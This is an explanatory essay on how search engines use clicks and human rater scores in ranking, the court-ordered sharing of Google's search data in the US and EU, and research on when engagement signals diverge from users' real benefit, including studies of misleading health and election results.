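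Raters' scores help Google interpret clicks. *Logging & Ranking*, an undated Google slide deck, describes how engineers start with a small amount of "ground truth", such as results that raters have judged good or bad. They look at how users behaved with those results, then search for the same patterns in the rest of the log. The presenter warns that this yields only "statistical correlations", and that more complex results pages make behaviour harder to interpret.

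Google also uses the scores to determine how much weight clicks receive. Oard quotes a description of Navboost in which the parameters of its functions are "learned by trying to maximize the IS ratings" of the rankings they produce. Suppose one parameter sets how far a page can rise because of its clicks. Engineers would try several values on a set of rated queries and keep the one whose rankings score highest. If raters consistently gave clickbait low grades, engineers would reject a value that let it rise too far. Google also gives RankBrain and DeepRank, two of its language models for ranking, a final round of training on IS data.

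The protection is only as good as the raters' judgment, and Google's documents list several weaknesses in that judgment. A 2018 document says raters may not understand technical queries and cannot accurately judge popularity. Another, from August 2021, says they undervalue fresh results. A document dated 28 January 2021 advises staff: "IS4 is an approximation of user utility-- treat it as such." It also tells them to look for real value to users and to support their conclusions with other metrics.

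Clicks can correct some of these errors, since they show what is popular and what has changed today. But raters and users can make the same mistake. If both favour the online pharmacy, tuning Navboost to IS won't stop its page from ranking well.

### How much the click data matters

The government argued that Google's exclusive distribution deals had given it far more click data than its rivals, and that this data made its results better. Google asked Edward Fox to test how much the volume of data affected its search quality. In his experiment, Google retrained six ranking components of a frozen copy of its search engine on less user data and compared the IS4@5 scores.

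| Comparison | Difference in IS4@5 |
|---|---|
| Google and Bing | 3.924 ± 0.328 |
| Google before and after retraining on less data | 0.113 ± 0.117 |

The loss from retraining was about 3% of Google's lead over Bing, with a margin of error that includes zero and extends up to about 6%. On 30 October 2023, Fox was asked what accounted for the other 97% of the lead. He said he had only guesses, but that "it's not from user interaction data".

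Douglas Oard, testifying for the government, argued that the experiment left out many of the data's effects. Google chose the six components for their expected effect on ordinary web links, not on indexing, spelling correction or the choice of features such as images and videos. Fox never stated that Google had retrained Glue. Yet IS4@5 counts features such as images and videos, so if one occupies the first position, web links can affect only 56% of the total weight.

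Oard also thought the measurements overstated Google's lead over Bing. Google tunes its ranking to IS and Bing doesn't, so the metric favours Google. Raters saw every query as it appears on a phone, although an internal document from August 2020 described Google as "comparable to Bing" on desktop computers. Some comparisons also used Bing results collected without giving Bing the user's location. If the true lead were half as large, the loss of 0.113 from retraining would be twice as large a share of it, about 6%.

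His remaining objections concern benefits that tests on a frozen system can't detect. Engineers study logs to find problems and decide which changes to launch. A frozen copy receives no fresh data, so testing it can't show what Instant Glue contributes on the day of a major news event. Oard also reported a "substantial effect" on rare queries, but the public version of his slides omits the figures. For scale, he quoted Nayak's testimony that removing Wikipedia from Google's index would lower IS by about half a point.

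Nayak testified that Google stops adding data when the benefit of more data no longer justifies the cost of processing it. From this, Oard inferred that 13 months of data must still be worth processing.

Fox's figure is therefore best read as an estimate of how much raters' scores for web ranking fall when six components have less data, not of what clicks are worth to Google as a whole. Because IS is based on raters' scores, a ranking that learned users' preferences from clicks could score worse on queries like "adobe", where users and editors preferred different pages. Oard's objections are good reasons to think 0.113 is too low, but his slides give no corrected total.

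### Who will receive the data

At the 2025 remedies hearing, Google argued that a competitor could use its logs to train a language model to imitate its rankings. This is still compatible with Fox's claim that click data explained little of Google's lead, because the logs also contain the order in which Google displayed the results. A competitor could learn from that order even if the clicks added little.

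The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia considered the concern overstated. It called this kind of data "the bread and butter of Google's scale advantage" and ordered Google to share the data underlying Glue and RankEmbed with qualified competitors at least twice, with an upper limit to be set later. Google does not have to share its models, ranking signals or raters' scores. The judge also declined to order Google to release data used to train its generative AI models.

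Competitors expected the most benefit on rare queries. Gabriel Weinberg of DuckDuckGo testified that the data could speed up his company's work on its own search index by years. But rare queries are the most likely to reveal who typed them, and privacy measures tend to remove such queries.

In a second opinion, issued on 5 December 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained who can receive the data. A competitor must meet security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to invest and compete in the market. It must prove this again every year. It may not sell or pass on the data without permission, and may use it only to serve people through a search engine, search advertising or an AI product that answers questions. The judge named Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI as companies that would have no trouble passing the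 yearly check.

Google appealed and asked the judge to suspend the order in the meantime. In May 2026 the judge refused for the time being because any sharing was still months away, Business Standard reported. The government must give 45 days' notice before sharing begins, and Google can then ask again. *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (Koenig, 2026) reported that the judge expressed concern about continuing delays in the preparations at a hearing on 30 October. The appeals court will hear arguments in January 2027, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (Perlman, 2026) reported on 23 November.

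The European Union has its own order under the Digital Markets Act, a law that places special duties on the largest online platforms. Google had offered rivals a European dataset since March 2024, but almost none took it. Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, explains its limits. The dataset included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed those exact words in the previous 13 months. It gave figures for a result only if at least five signed-in users in the same country, on the same type of device, had seen it. The data was on average four and a half months old when it arrived. The sinus query might pass the first test, but a version that added the user's age and other medicines almost certainly wouldn't.

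On 16 July 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to provide daily records with more precise locations, for up to five years and at a price based on the cost of sharing. AI chatbots that search the web also qualify to receive them. The Commission relies partly on contracts to protect users. According to European Law Blog's *Overlapping GDPR and DMA Competences to Assess Anonymisation*, recipients may not try to identify people or link the records to other data, and must undergo independent audits. The analysis adds that the decision leaves open what happens if a national data protection authority finds these safeguards inadequate.

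Google appealed against the EU's order to share search data on 28 September 2026, according to Mint's *Google challenges EU search-data order* (2026). It argues that the data could expose users' health problems, relationships and other private matters. DuckDuckGo, which promotes itself on privacy, considers the Commission's safeguards sound. Google must start sharing the data in January 2027 unless the EU's General Court grants its request to suspend the order. The court had announced no timetable as of 2 November, according to *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) by the law firm Macfarlanes. The court took about three months to rule on similar requests from ByteDance and Amazon. At that pace, it would rule on Google's request around the end of the year.

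## Why the signals diverge from what benefits users

A competitor that trains a ranking function on Google's click data will learn the preferences in that data, including the mistaken ones. Suppose judges who know the subject and have read both pages agree that page A is the better result for a query, but 65 of 100 preference pairs in the log favour page B. RankNet's loss is lowest when B's score exceeds A's by ln(65/35), or 0.619. The total loss over the 100 pairs is then 64.7, compared with 69.3 if the two pages scored equally and 83.3 if A led by 0.619. Training therefore moves the scores away from the judges' order.

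More data of the same kind only narrows the uncertainty in the model's estimate. If the comparisons are independent, 100 of them give a 95% confidence interval of 0.21 to 1.03 for the score difference, and 10,000 in the same proportion give 0.58 to 0.66. As clicks accumulate, it also takes more expert judgments to offset them. Thirty extra pairs in A's favour would balance the first 100 comparisons, but a million comparisons would need 300,000. Engineers can give each judged pair more weight, but they then have to decide that clicks on this kind of query should be trusted less.

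### Four reasons to prefer the worse page

Users might choose page B over page A, the health service's advice on sinus infections, because B's title promises more than the page delivers. An article called "The one-day sinus cure" would attract clicks even if it contained nothing useful. Click models are designed to separate this attraction from satisfaction, and Lehman listed clickbait among the problems that would arise if Google ranked purely by clicks.

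Users may also choose on impulse what they wouldn't choose on reflection. If B is the forum thread, it contains the alarming stories its title suggested, and a worried reader may keep scrolling while knowing that a short official page would be more useful. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that models trained on behaviour favour fast, emotional reactions because these are more frequent than considered judgments and vary less from person to person, which makes them easier to predict. Her argument concerns social media, where people react to many items in quick succession.

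Third, a user may be satisfied with a wrong answer that they cannot check on the spot. Most sinus infections clear up without antibiotics, so a customer who takes the pharmacy's antibiotics and recovers a week later will probably credit the tablets, and the recovery will seem to confirm the wrong answer. Users soon discover other errors, such as wrong opening hours, when they act on them.

Finally, a result that satisfies the user may harm other people. Unnecessary antibiotics help resistant bacteria spread, which harms future patients more than the person who bought the tablets. A user could know this and still prefer the pharmacy. Giving users better information about their own interests wouldn't fix this, because the preference pair contains no information about the other people affected.

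Clicks can also harm later users by changing what they see. Lerman describes the MusicLab experiment, in which people listened to songs by unknown artists, ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs came to dominate, but these differed between identical settings, and a song's quality, measured separately, was a poor predictor of its success.

Measuring dwell time corrects only some of these mismatches. Suppose an engine discards a preference for a page if the user left that page within 30 seconds. The table applies this rule to the 65 preferences for B and the 35 for A, using invented numbers of short visits.

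| Why users preferred B | Visits under 30 seconds | Preferences left for B and A | Fitted score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The title oversold the page | 40 of B's 65 | 25 and 35 | 0.34 in A's favour |
| Impulse | 10 of A's 35 | 65 and 25 | 0.96 in B's favour |
| A wrong answer they couldn't check | None | 65 and 35 | 0.62 in B's favour |
| The cost fell on others | None | 65 and 35 | 0.62 in B's favour |

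The rule corrects for the misleading title because disappointed visitors leave quickly. It makes the impulse problem worse because people stay on a gripping page, while some finish a concise one in under half a minute. Visitors who believe a wrong answer read it for as long as they would a right one. A survey might reveal the forum readers' regret, but not the pharmacy customers' mistake.

### When people act against their own preferences

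Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that users' impulsive choices can mislead even a platform that aims only to benefit them. They compare the platform to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have wanted more chips, or may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

Their model describes a user browsing a stream of items, such as posts or videos, with two systems sharing control of the user's decisions. System 1 reacts to the current item, while system 2 thinks ahead. The model treats system 2's preferences as the user's real ones. If the item appeals to system 1, the user automatically moves on to the next one. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether the user continues.

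The outcome depends on three properties of the content. Its value v is what an average item is worth to system 2 while the user is still interested. Its span is set by q, the probability after each item that system 2 still wants more. Its moreishness p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. For each item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever they would otherwise be doing.

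A session begins with the items the user wants, on average 1/(1 − q) of them, each with a net value of v − W. System 1 then holds the user for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each a pure loss of W. Adding the two phases gives

Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Using System 2, the user can anticipate this and stays away from the platform if the expected utility is negative. The table shows some results for v = 1.5 and W = 1.

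| Content | q | p | Average session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5.0 | 2.50 |
| Holds genuine interest for longer | 0.87 | 0 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6.0 | 1.50 |
| Still more moreish | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Too moreish | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

A platform that sees only session lengths cannot distinguish the second row from the fourth. Both changes raised the average session from 5 items to 7.5, but one increased the user's utility by 50% and the other reduced it to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only moreishness varies, the content with the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility. Engagement would rise steadily until the user abruptly left.

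Moreish content can benefit users if it is also more valuable. If v in this example rose with moreishness, as 1.5 + 0.8p, utility would climb from 2.5 to 3.5 at p = 0.5. Engagement and utility would increase together up to that point. Beyond it, sessions would keep getting longer while utility fell, reaching zero at about p = 0.86.

The paper shows that when the most engaging content isn't the best for users, it must be more moreish than the best content, or hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item, or both. A long series of instructional videos does the second if one short video would have been enough. Maximising engagement is nearly optimal if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. For example, if moreishness p never exceeds 0.05, value v stays within 0.02 of 1.5, and sessions with the best content last 5 items, the user loses at most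 0.28 in utility.

The model assumes that items are independent draws from the same distribution and that users can predict how much they will gain from a visit. It also describes streams of content, whereas someone looking up opening hours feels no pull from one item to the next, so moreishness is probably low for much of web search. But search results vary greatly in value, so the condition that items have roughly equal value often isn't met. Someone who has to read three vague pages instead of one clear one engages more but benefits less.

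Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, model a situation closer to a results page, in which the user picks one option from several. Each option has an enrichment value, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation value, its immediate appeal. The user chooses the option with the highest score:

Choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

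Ratings follow the same formula with a larger λ, because the researchers assume people reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it. The table uses λ = 0.25 for choices and λ = 0.75 for ratings, both typical values in their simulations, but its enrichment and temptation values are invented.

| Page | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health service | 8 | 2 | 3.50 | 6.50 |
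| Forum thread | 3 | 8 | 6.75 | 4.25 |

The user clicks on the forum but would rate the health service higher. Without the forum on the page, the same user would read the official advice, unless something elsewhere had a choice score above 3.5. In this model, a single tempting result can keep the user from choosing any number of better ones. Ordinary models of choice don't allow an extra option to make the user worse off, because the user is free to ignore it.

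Showing only the most enriching options can also fail, because users may not choose them. One of the researchers rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight with little else to do. The recommended strategy therefore weighs how enriching an item is, how likely the user is to choose it, and what they would do otherwise.

In simulations with 1,000 users, this strategy did better than ranking by clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone. Ranking by clicks did better than ranking by ratings when the platform's items were more enriching but less tempting than the alternatives, because it kept users away from those less enriching alternatives. So more engagement can benefit users even when they choose partly on impulse.

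These results depend on simulated users who follow the model. Another test used real film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, but the researchers had to simulate the clicks and assumed that temptation did not affect the ratings. Anwar and colleagues also cite a study of actual behaviour on the DVD rental service Quickflix, in which Milkman and colleagues illustrated a difference between the films customers put on their rental lists and the order in which they watched them. Neither that study nor the simulations measure how often people click on a web search result because it tempts them.

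### Noise, extremes and strategic publishers

The way a search engine optimises a signal can widen the gap between the signal and what benefits users. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms of Goodhart's law as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when a measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, including because of random noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Suppose a page's measured score is its true benefit plus a random error, both normally distributed with the same variance. Pages that score 2 points above average will then have a true benefit only about 1 point above average, because high scores are partly luck. The engine will overestimate its top results, but it can correct for this statistically, and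 more data will reduce the error. If page B's 65 to 35 majority comes from a misleading title, the problem is different, because that error favours B every time.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a signal into a range where its usual relationship with user benefit breaks down. A three-minute visit is generally a better sign than a ten-second one, but an engine that keeps promoting pages with longer visits will eventually favour those where people stay for half an hour. Many of these will be forums and serialised stories instead of clear answers. *Embedded Agency* notes that such failures are harder to anticipate than noise because the change can be sudden.

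The harm from optimising a satisfaction measure depends on how often the measure is badly wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising the measure further doesn't help the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of errors. If very large errors are common enough, most of the highest-scoring pages will be ones with enormous errors in their scores.

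Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure without affecting the goal. People may stay longer on useful pages, but splitting an article into ten parts makes readers stay longer without making the article more useful.

In adversarial Goodhart, someone deliberately games the measure. Publishers can write titles to attract clicks, put the answer at the end of a long page to extend visits, or pay for fake clicks. Engineers can limit how far clicks move a page in the ranking, which helps against extreme values, but a publisher may need only a small gain to overtake a competitor. Publishers can also adapt to each new rule. Ordinary users act strategically too. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 of whom had interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what other people saw.

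### The Bing bug

Engagement metrics can mislead even when publishers do not manipulate them. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) report in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that a bug in a Bing experiment gave some users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Two of Bing's main long-term goals were a larger share of all search queries and more revenue per search, so the broken version looked like a great success by these measures.

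Users issued more queries because the first results hadn't answered their questions. They clicked more advertisements because these were now more relevant compared with the results. Kohavi and colleagues liken this to a shop raising its prices, which brings in more money at first but drives customers away over time.

They explain the problem by splitting the monthly number of queries into three factors:

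Queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose 1,000 users have 10 sessions each, with 2 queries per session, or 20,000 queries in total. If worse results reduce this to 9 sessions per user but raise the queries per session to 2.45, the total rises to 22,050. By query count, the engine appears to have grown by about 10%, although people are using it less often.

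The experiment's design fixes the number of users in each group, so only queries per session and sessions per user can show its effect. Queries per session can fall because users succeed or because they give up, so Bing wanted it to fall only if users were still completing their tasks. Bing chose sessions per user as the key metric to increase, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often. It still looked at revenue, but did not want to raise it if that meant fewer return visits.

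Sessions per user still measures engagement, and people also return for reasons other than satisfaction. A worried reader who goes back to a sinus forum the next day adds a session, and a pharmacy customer may add one when they next catch a cold.

### How far the defence reaches

Search users state what they want in a query, whereas a social media feed has to infer it. This limits both clickbait and impulsive clicks, since a celebrity story can't easily rank highly for a query about antibiotics if the engine also checks that results are on topic. But the forum, the pharmacy and the health service are all on topic, and the query doesn't help an engine determine which of them is right. Some queries already contain the mistake. A person who asks which antibiotic clears a sinus infection fastest assumes that they need one, and the pharmacy's page closely matches that query.

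Users can also switch to another engine. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a better alternative raises W and forces a platform to offer users more. If W rose from 1 to 1.2 in the earlier example, users would leave once moreishness exceeded 0.56 instead of 0.71. Kohavi and colleagues rely on the same idea when they predict that customers will move to competitors, but they don't measure how many do. Switching protects users best from faults they notice. A user who believes what the pharmacy's page says has no reason to try another engine, and an engine trained on similar clicks might show the same page.

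The argument from long-term retention has better evidence. After one 47-day experiment at Bing, the effect on sessions per user took about three weeks to fade. When a bug gave another group a very bad experience, the group had still not fully recovered after three months. People do remember bad results, and an engine that tracks return visits can detect this.

However, sessions per user is a difficult metric to use for small changes. Running an experiment for longer normally makes an estimate more precise, but here the margin of error hardly shrinks because the differences between users also grow. Engineers instead need to include more users in the test each day. Retention is also only a minimum standard. In Kleinberg's model, people keep returning as long as they are slightly better off than they would be elsewhere, even if moreish content has removed nearly all the benefit. Users who are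 content with a wrong answer, or whose choices harm only others, may never leave.

Human raters also make mistakes. The 65 to 35 example assumed informed judges, but a search engine's operators usually cannot verify that. Paid assessors often disagree with their own earlier ratings, and in the "adobe" case, clicks reflected what users wanted more accurately than the editors' ratings did. A conflict between clicks and ratings therefore does not prove that the users are wrong.

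This is a good reason not to treat ratings as the truth, but it doesn't make the clicks more accurate. To find out which page was better for people with sinus infections, researchers would need to know what those people believed and did after reading each one.

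## What studies of search have found about harm

Several research teams have asked people what they believed after searching, mostly about medical treatments, because those answers can be checked independently against reviews of clinical trials. Their experiments show that a misleading results page can leave people worse informed than if they hadn't searched. It is harder to establish whether training on clicks produces such pages. That would take evidence that users prefer misleading results, that a working search engine's ranking learns this preference, and that the ranking then leads people to worse decisions.

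### Clicks follow beliefs

*Beliefs and Biases in Web Search* (White, 2013) studied yes-or-no health questions using a survey, the logs of a web search engine and human labels for its results. Searchers favoured positive answers more than physicians' answers to the questions justified. According to a summary in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias in Online Health Search* (Hashavit, Wang and colleagues, 2021), the search engine also favoured positive answers, regardless of the truth, and almost half of the searches ended in a wrong answer.

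White and Hassan (2014), in *Content Bias in Online Health Search*, studied search results for questions about whether a treatment works. On average, 80.69% of the top ten results for a treatment query reported that the treatment helped, 12.29% were inconclusive and 7.01% reported that it didn't help. These figures appear in Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017), *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions*. The percentages alone don't show bias, because four in five of the treatments people look up might work. But White and Hassan also compared the results with authoritative medical sources and found that they leaned towards wrong answers, amplifying a bias that searchers already had.

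Clicks are only one possible cause of this lean. White and Hassan also found bias in the engine's index, so even a ranking function that ignored clicks would have ranked an unbalanced set of pages. Certain ranking signals and query words also favoured biased results. A later Microsoft patent, *Compensating for individualized bias of search users* (Horvitz, Awadallah and White, 2018), suggests replacing loaded words before the search runs. For example, the engine could change "help" to "treat", or replace "cause" with a neutral "and".

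The patent also describes how to look for biased clicking in a log. Engineers compare the clicks on each of the top results with the expected number, then check whether words in the captions, such as alarming terms, explain the difference. A patent isn't evidence that Bing does any of this.

In *Belief Dynamics in Web Search*, White writes that people's prior beliefs influence which results they click, and that these clicks can skew a machine-learned ranking when a search engine combines them across many searchers. The article's experiment examined how searching changes people's beliefs, not how biased clicks affect rankings.

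### How results pages change medical decisions

Hashavit and colleagues tested how well people judge medical treatments using real search engines. They recruited 117 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to advise a friend on whether a treatment worked. Participants chose their own search engine, earned 20 cents for each correct answer and lost 20 cents for each wrong one. Physicians had determined the correct answers from Cochrane reviews, which combine evidence from clinical trials.

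Participants answered 540 questions, not counting five "don't know" replies. They were right 47% of the time, overestimated the treatment 34% of the time and underestimated it 19% of the time. They had almost equal opportunities for both errors, since they could overestimate the 351 treatments that were ineffective or unproven and underestimate the 346 that were effective or unproven. They overestimated about 52% of the first group and underestimated about 30% of the second.

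Poor sources don't explain these errors. PubMed, an index of medical research, supplied the most answers (31%), and Cochrane's own website supplied another 12%. Answers from PubMed were the least accurate and the most likely to overestimate a treatment. Some participants wrongly concluded that melatonin treats dementia. In one of the passages they cited, the Mayo Clinic, a well-known American hospital, had written only that melatonin "might help improve sleep" in people with dementia.

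This study had no comparison group that answered without searching, so it can't show whether search made people more or less accurate. Pogacar and colleagues included such a comparison when they asked 60 university students to judge ten treatments as helpful, unhelpful or inconclusive. According to Cochrane reviews, five of the treatments worked and five didn't, so "inconclusive" was always wrong.

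Each student judged two treatments without any search results. For each of the other eight, the student saw a page of ten results, of which either eight or two were correct. The researchers also placed the first correct result either at the top or in third place. Students could open the results but couldn't enter a new query. The table gives the share of correct decisions, averaged from the figures for each treatment.

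| Treatments | No results | Eight of ten results wrong | Eight of ten results right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five that don't work | 38% | 10% | 56% |
| Five that work | 48% | 37% | 73% |
| All ten | 43% | 23% | 65% |

When most results were wrong, the share of decisions that were the opposite of the truth rose from 20% to 38%. None of the students who saw mostly wrong results about cinnamon for diabetes realised that it doesn't work, although half of those without results did. Students who said they knew a treatment well made correct decisions 34% of the time after seeing misleading pages, compared with 20% for other students, but they did no better than students without results.

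The imbalance of eight to two only partly matches what White and Hassan found on a real search engine, though Pogacar and colleagues call the two similar. The 80.69% average covers effective treatments as well as ineffective ones, so the share of misleading results for an ineffective treatment may be lower. A page on which eight of ten results deny that an effective treatment works would be very unusual. The first row of the table is therefore closer to what people might encounter, and it shows the larger drop.

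Whether most results were right or wrong mattered more than their order. When most were right, accuracy was 70% with a correct result at the top and 59% with the first correct result in third place. When most were wrong, accuracy was 23% in both cases. Overall, this placement had no statistically significant effect on accuracy.

Students clicked on an average of 3.73 results before making a correct decision and 3.02 before making one that was the opposite of the truth. More engagement was associated with better decisions in this experiment, perhaps because careful students read more and judged better. A ranking that satisfied people with fewer clicks might have looked more efficient while leaving more of them misinformed.

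The students in Pogacar and colleagues' study were judging treatments for conditions they probably didn't have, and nobody followed up with them afterwards. People with firm views may also be harder to influence. *Belief Dynamics and Biases in Web Search*, by White and Horvitz, measured people's beliefs about treatments before, during and after searching, and found that their earlier beliefs and confidence still affected what they believed afterwards. Pogacar and colleagues didn't ask for earlier beliefs, because students might have been reluctant to change an answer they had already given. Their figures therefore show how much a group's accuracy changed, but not which students changed their minds.

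In White's experiment on yes-or-no questions, people still made mistakes when most results supported the correct answer and all of those ranked above the rest. They answered correctly up to 74.9% of the time when the answer was "yes", but only 63.1% when it was "no".

Pogacar and colleagues also recount the case of Wei Zexi, a 21-year-old Chinese student with a rare cancer who learned through Baidu of a hospital offering an experimental treatment. His family reportedly spent 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) on it after conventional treatment had failed. It didn't help, and he died in April 2016. But he had apparently found the hospital through an advertisement, so the case isn't evidence about rankings trained on clicks. After a public outcry, China required search engines to label advertisements clearly.

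### Search rankings and voters

The best-known experiments on ranking and belief concern elections. In *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME) and Its Possible Impact on the Outcomes of Elections*, Epstein and Robertson (2015) reported five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants read about the candidates through a mock search engine whose rankings favoured one candidate, a rival or neither. Biased rankings shifted voting preferences by 20% or more, and the researchers could disguise the bias so that people showed no awareness of it.

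The percentages are relative to the number of people who supported the favoured candidate beforehand. If 50 out of 100 people supported her before searching and 60 did afterwards, the shift is 20%, although her share of the vote rose by only 10 percentage points.

In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment with 3,600 people in 39 countries. Preferences shifted by 39.0%, close to the 37.1% of a comparable earlier experiment. Warning people that the ranking was biased reduced the shift to 22.1%, and a more detailed warning reduced it to 13.8%. Only alternating the results that favoured each candidate eliminated the shift. This is a strong replication, but two of the researchers had run the original experiments.

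A separate team, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), questioned whether the order of results is what changes people's minds. In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, they showed people search results on debated topics. Every list contained a balanced set of viewpoints, and only the order favoured one side. How strongly it favoured that side made no difference to people's attitudes. Further analysis suggested that people adopt whichever view is most common among the results they read.

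This would also explain why, in the medical experiment, the mix of results mattered more than the rank of the first correct one. But on a real search engine, mix and rank are hard to separate, because few people read past the first page of results. A ranking function that moves a result from tenth place to eleventh effectively removes it from the mix.

These experiments measured preferences immediately after one session with an artificial search engine. In an election campaign, voters also hear from friends, newspapers and the candidates, and many have already made up their minds. The results show that someone who controls a ranking could influence undecided people who rely on it, but not that any search engine has done so or that training on clicks would consistently favour one candidate.

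*All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people notice manipulated rankings. In three workshops in late 2025, 21 participants compared a word-matching ranker, BM25, with a neural one, MonoT5. The neural ranker did far better on "famous doctor", a query that required some understanding of meaning, with an NDCG of 1 against 0.09. Participants also examined a ranking that the researchers had manipulated. The trust they had built up in the neural ranker made them less critical, and manipulations went undetected. The workshops were small and didn't measure changes in belief, so they don't replicate the election experiments, but they suggest that a ranker's good performance on ordinary queries can make people less likely to notice its failures.

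### Searching to check the news

Researchers chose the search results in the experiments on treatments and elections, but Aslett and colleagues (2024) let people use real search engines in *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase Its Perceived Veracity*. Across five studies, people who searched online to check a false news article became more likely to believe it. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned lower-quality sources.

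Aslett and colleagues suggest that people's choice of query is part of the reason. Readers often search for distinctive words from the article, and these may appear mainly on other low-quality sites that repeat the story. This gap in reliable coverage is called a data void. For example, if a false article names an invented syndrome, a search for that name may find only pages that present it as real.

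*Query Smarter, Trust Better* (Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the only one of the five studies that recorded queries. Of the 765 queries about misleading articles, 46.3% came from searches that ended with the person believing the article.

| | Recognised the article as misleading | Believed the article |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 411 | 354 |
| Average number of queries in a search | 1.82 | 1.53 |
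| Average source quality of results (out of 100) | 87.3 | 82.9 |

The quality scores come from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, and cover only about 30% of the pages people found. People who were misled also used more words from the headline in their queries and kept using them as they searched. People tended to see somewhat better sources as they made more queries, although the correlation was weak (0.15). These associations may not be causal, because more sceptical people may both search longer and word their queries differently.

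In a simulation, Elsweiler and colleagues had a language model write queries about 17 false articles and sent the queries to Bing. The quality of the results depended on which part of the article the model had read first and on how it reworded its queries. The researchers then tested interface changes meant to encourage better searching, with limited success. However, reading the full list of results seemed to help people write better queries.

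The data include no clicks, so they can't show whether users preferred the misleading pages or whether a ranking function had learned to promote them. Matching the words of the query could produce similar results. If nearly all the pages containing those words were wrong, even a search engine that ignored clicks would have difficulty finding accurate ones.

### What users choose and what Google shows them

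To tell whether a search engine promotes partisan or unreliable news, researchers need to know which results it displayed and which ones people opened. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2023) collected both from several hundred people around the 2018 and 2020 US elections. *Users Choose to Engage with More Partisan News than They Are Exposed to on Google Search* combined surveys with participants' browser records.

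In both years, people chose news sites that matched their own political side more closely than the sites in their Google results did. They also chose unreliable sites more often than Google showed them. Both patterns held for the results they clicked and for their browsing overall. Robertson and colleagues concluded that users' own choices, more than Google's ranking, drove their engagement with partisan and unreliable news.

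This is evidence against the simple account that an algorithm feeds moderate users increasingly partisan material, because the results would then have been more partisan than the users' choices. It doesn't show that Google's ranking was neutral or unaffected by clicks. The study rated whole news sites, so it could miss a misleading article on a respectable site. It also didn't compare Google's ranking with one trained on different data.

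One might expect a ranking function trained on partisan choices to produce partisan results, but pooling everyone's choices can have the opposite effect. Suppose 60% of left-leaning users prefer a left-leaning news site to a neutral one, but only 10% of right-leaning users do. The share of preference pairs in favour of the left-leaning site then depends on who enters the query:

| Left-leaning share of searchers | Pairs favouring the left-leaning site | Site that ranks higher |
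|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | Neutral |
| 80% | 50% | Tie |
| 95% | 57.5% | Left-leaning |

With an even mix of users, the model ranks the neutral site first, even though most users on the left prefer the left-leaning site. If users on the right have mirror-image preferences, the neutral site also ranks above the right-leaning one. A ranking function that learns from users' choices can therefore produce results that are less partisan than those choices.

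The protection disappears when one side dominates the data. This can happen when a query uses words that mainly one side uses, because Navboost counts clicks separately for each query and location. Personalising the ranking from each user's history would have a similar effect, since it would compare the sites using only that person's choices.

Pooling clicks also can't correct an error that most users share. The searchers in White's study favoured positive health answers overall, and no opposing group cancelled out their clicks. Training on users' choices may therefore be riskier for questions such as whether an ineffective treatment works than for partisan news, even though the public worries more about search engines' handling of politics.

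### How publishers adapt

Publishers, as well as users, influence what a ranking function learns, because they change their pages to rank higher. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) monitored Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year using 7,392 product-review queries. They paid particular attention to affiliate marketing, in which a site earns a commission when a reader follows its link and buys something.

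Only a small share of the product reviews on the web used affiliate links, but most of the search results did. Pages that relied more on these links tended to have simpler content, and large-scale affiliate spam campaigns reached the results of all three search engines. It was also increasingly difficult to distinguish ordinary commercial content from spam.

The study is good evidence that highly ranked pages are not representative of what is available, but it doesn't show why they rank highly. Affiliate sites may attract more clicks, match query words better or collect more links, and the researchers couldn't see which signals the engines used. They also didn't measure whether readers bought worse products.

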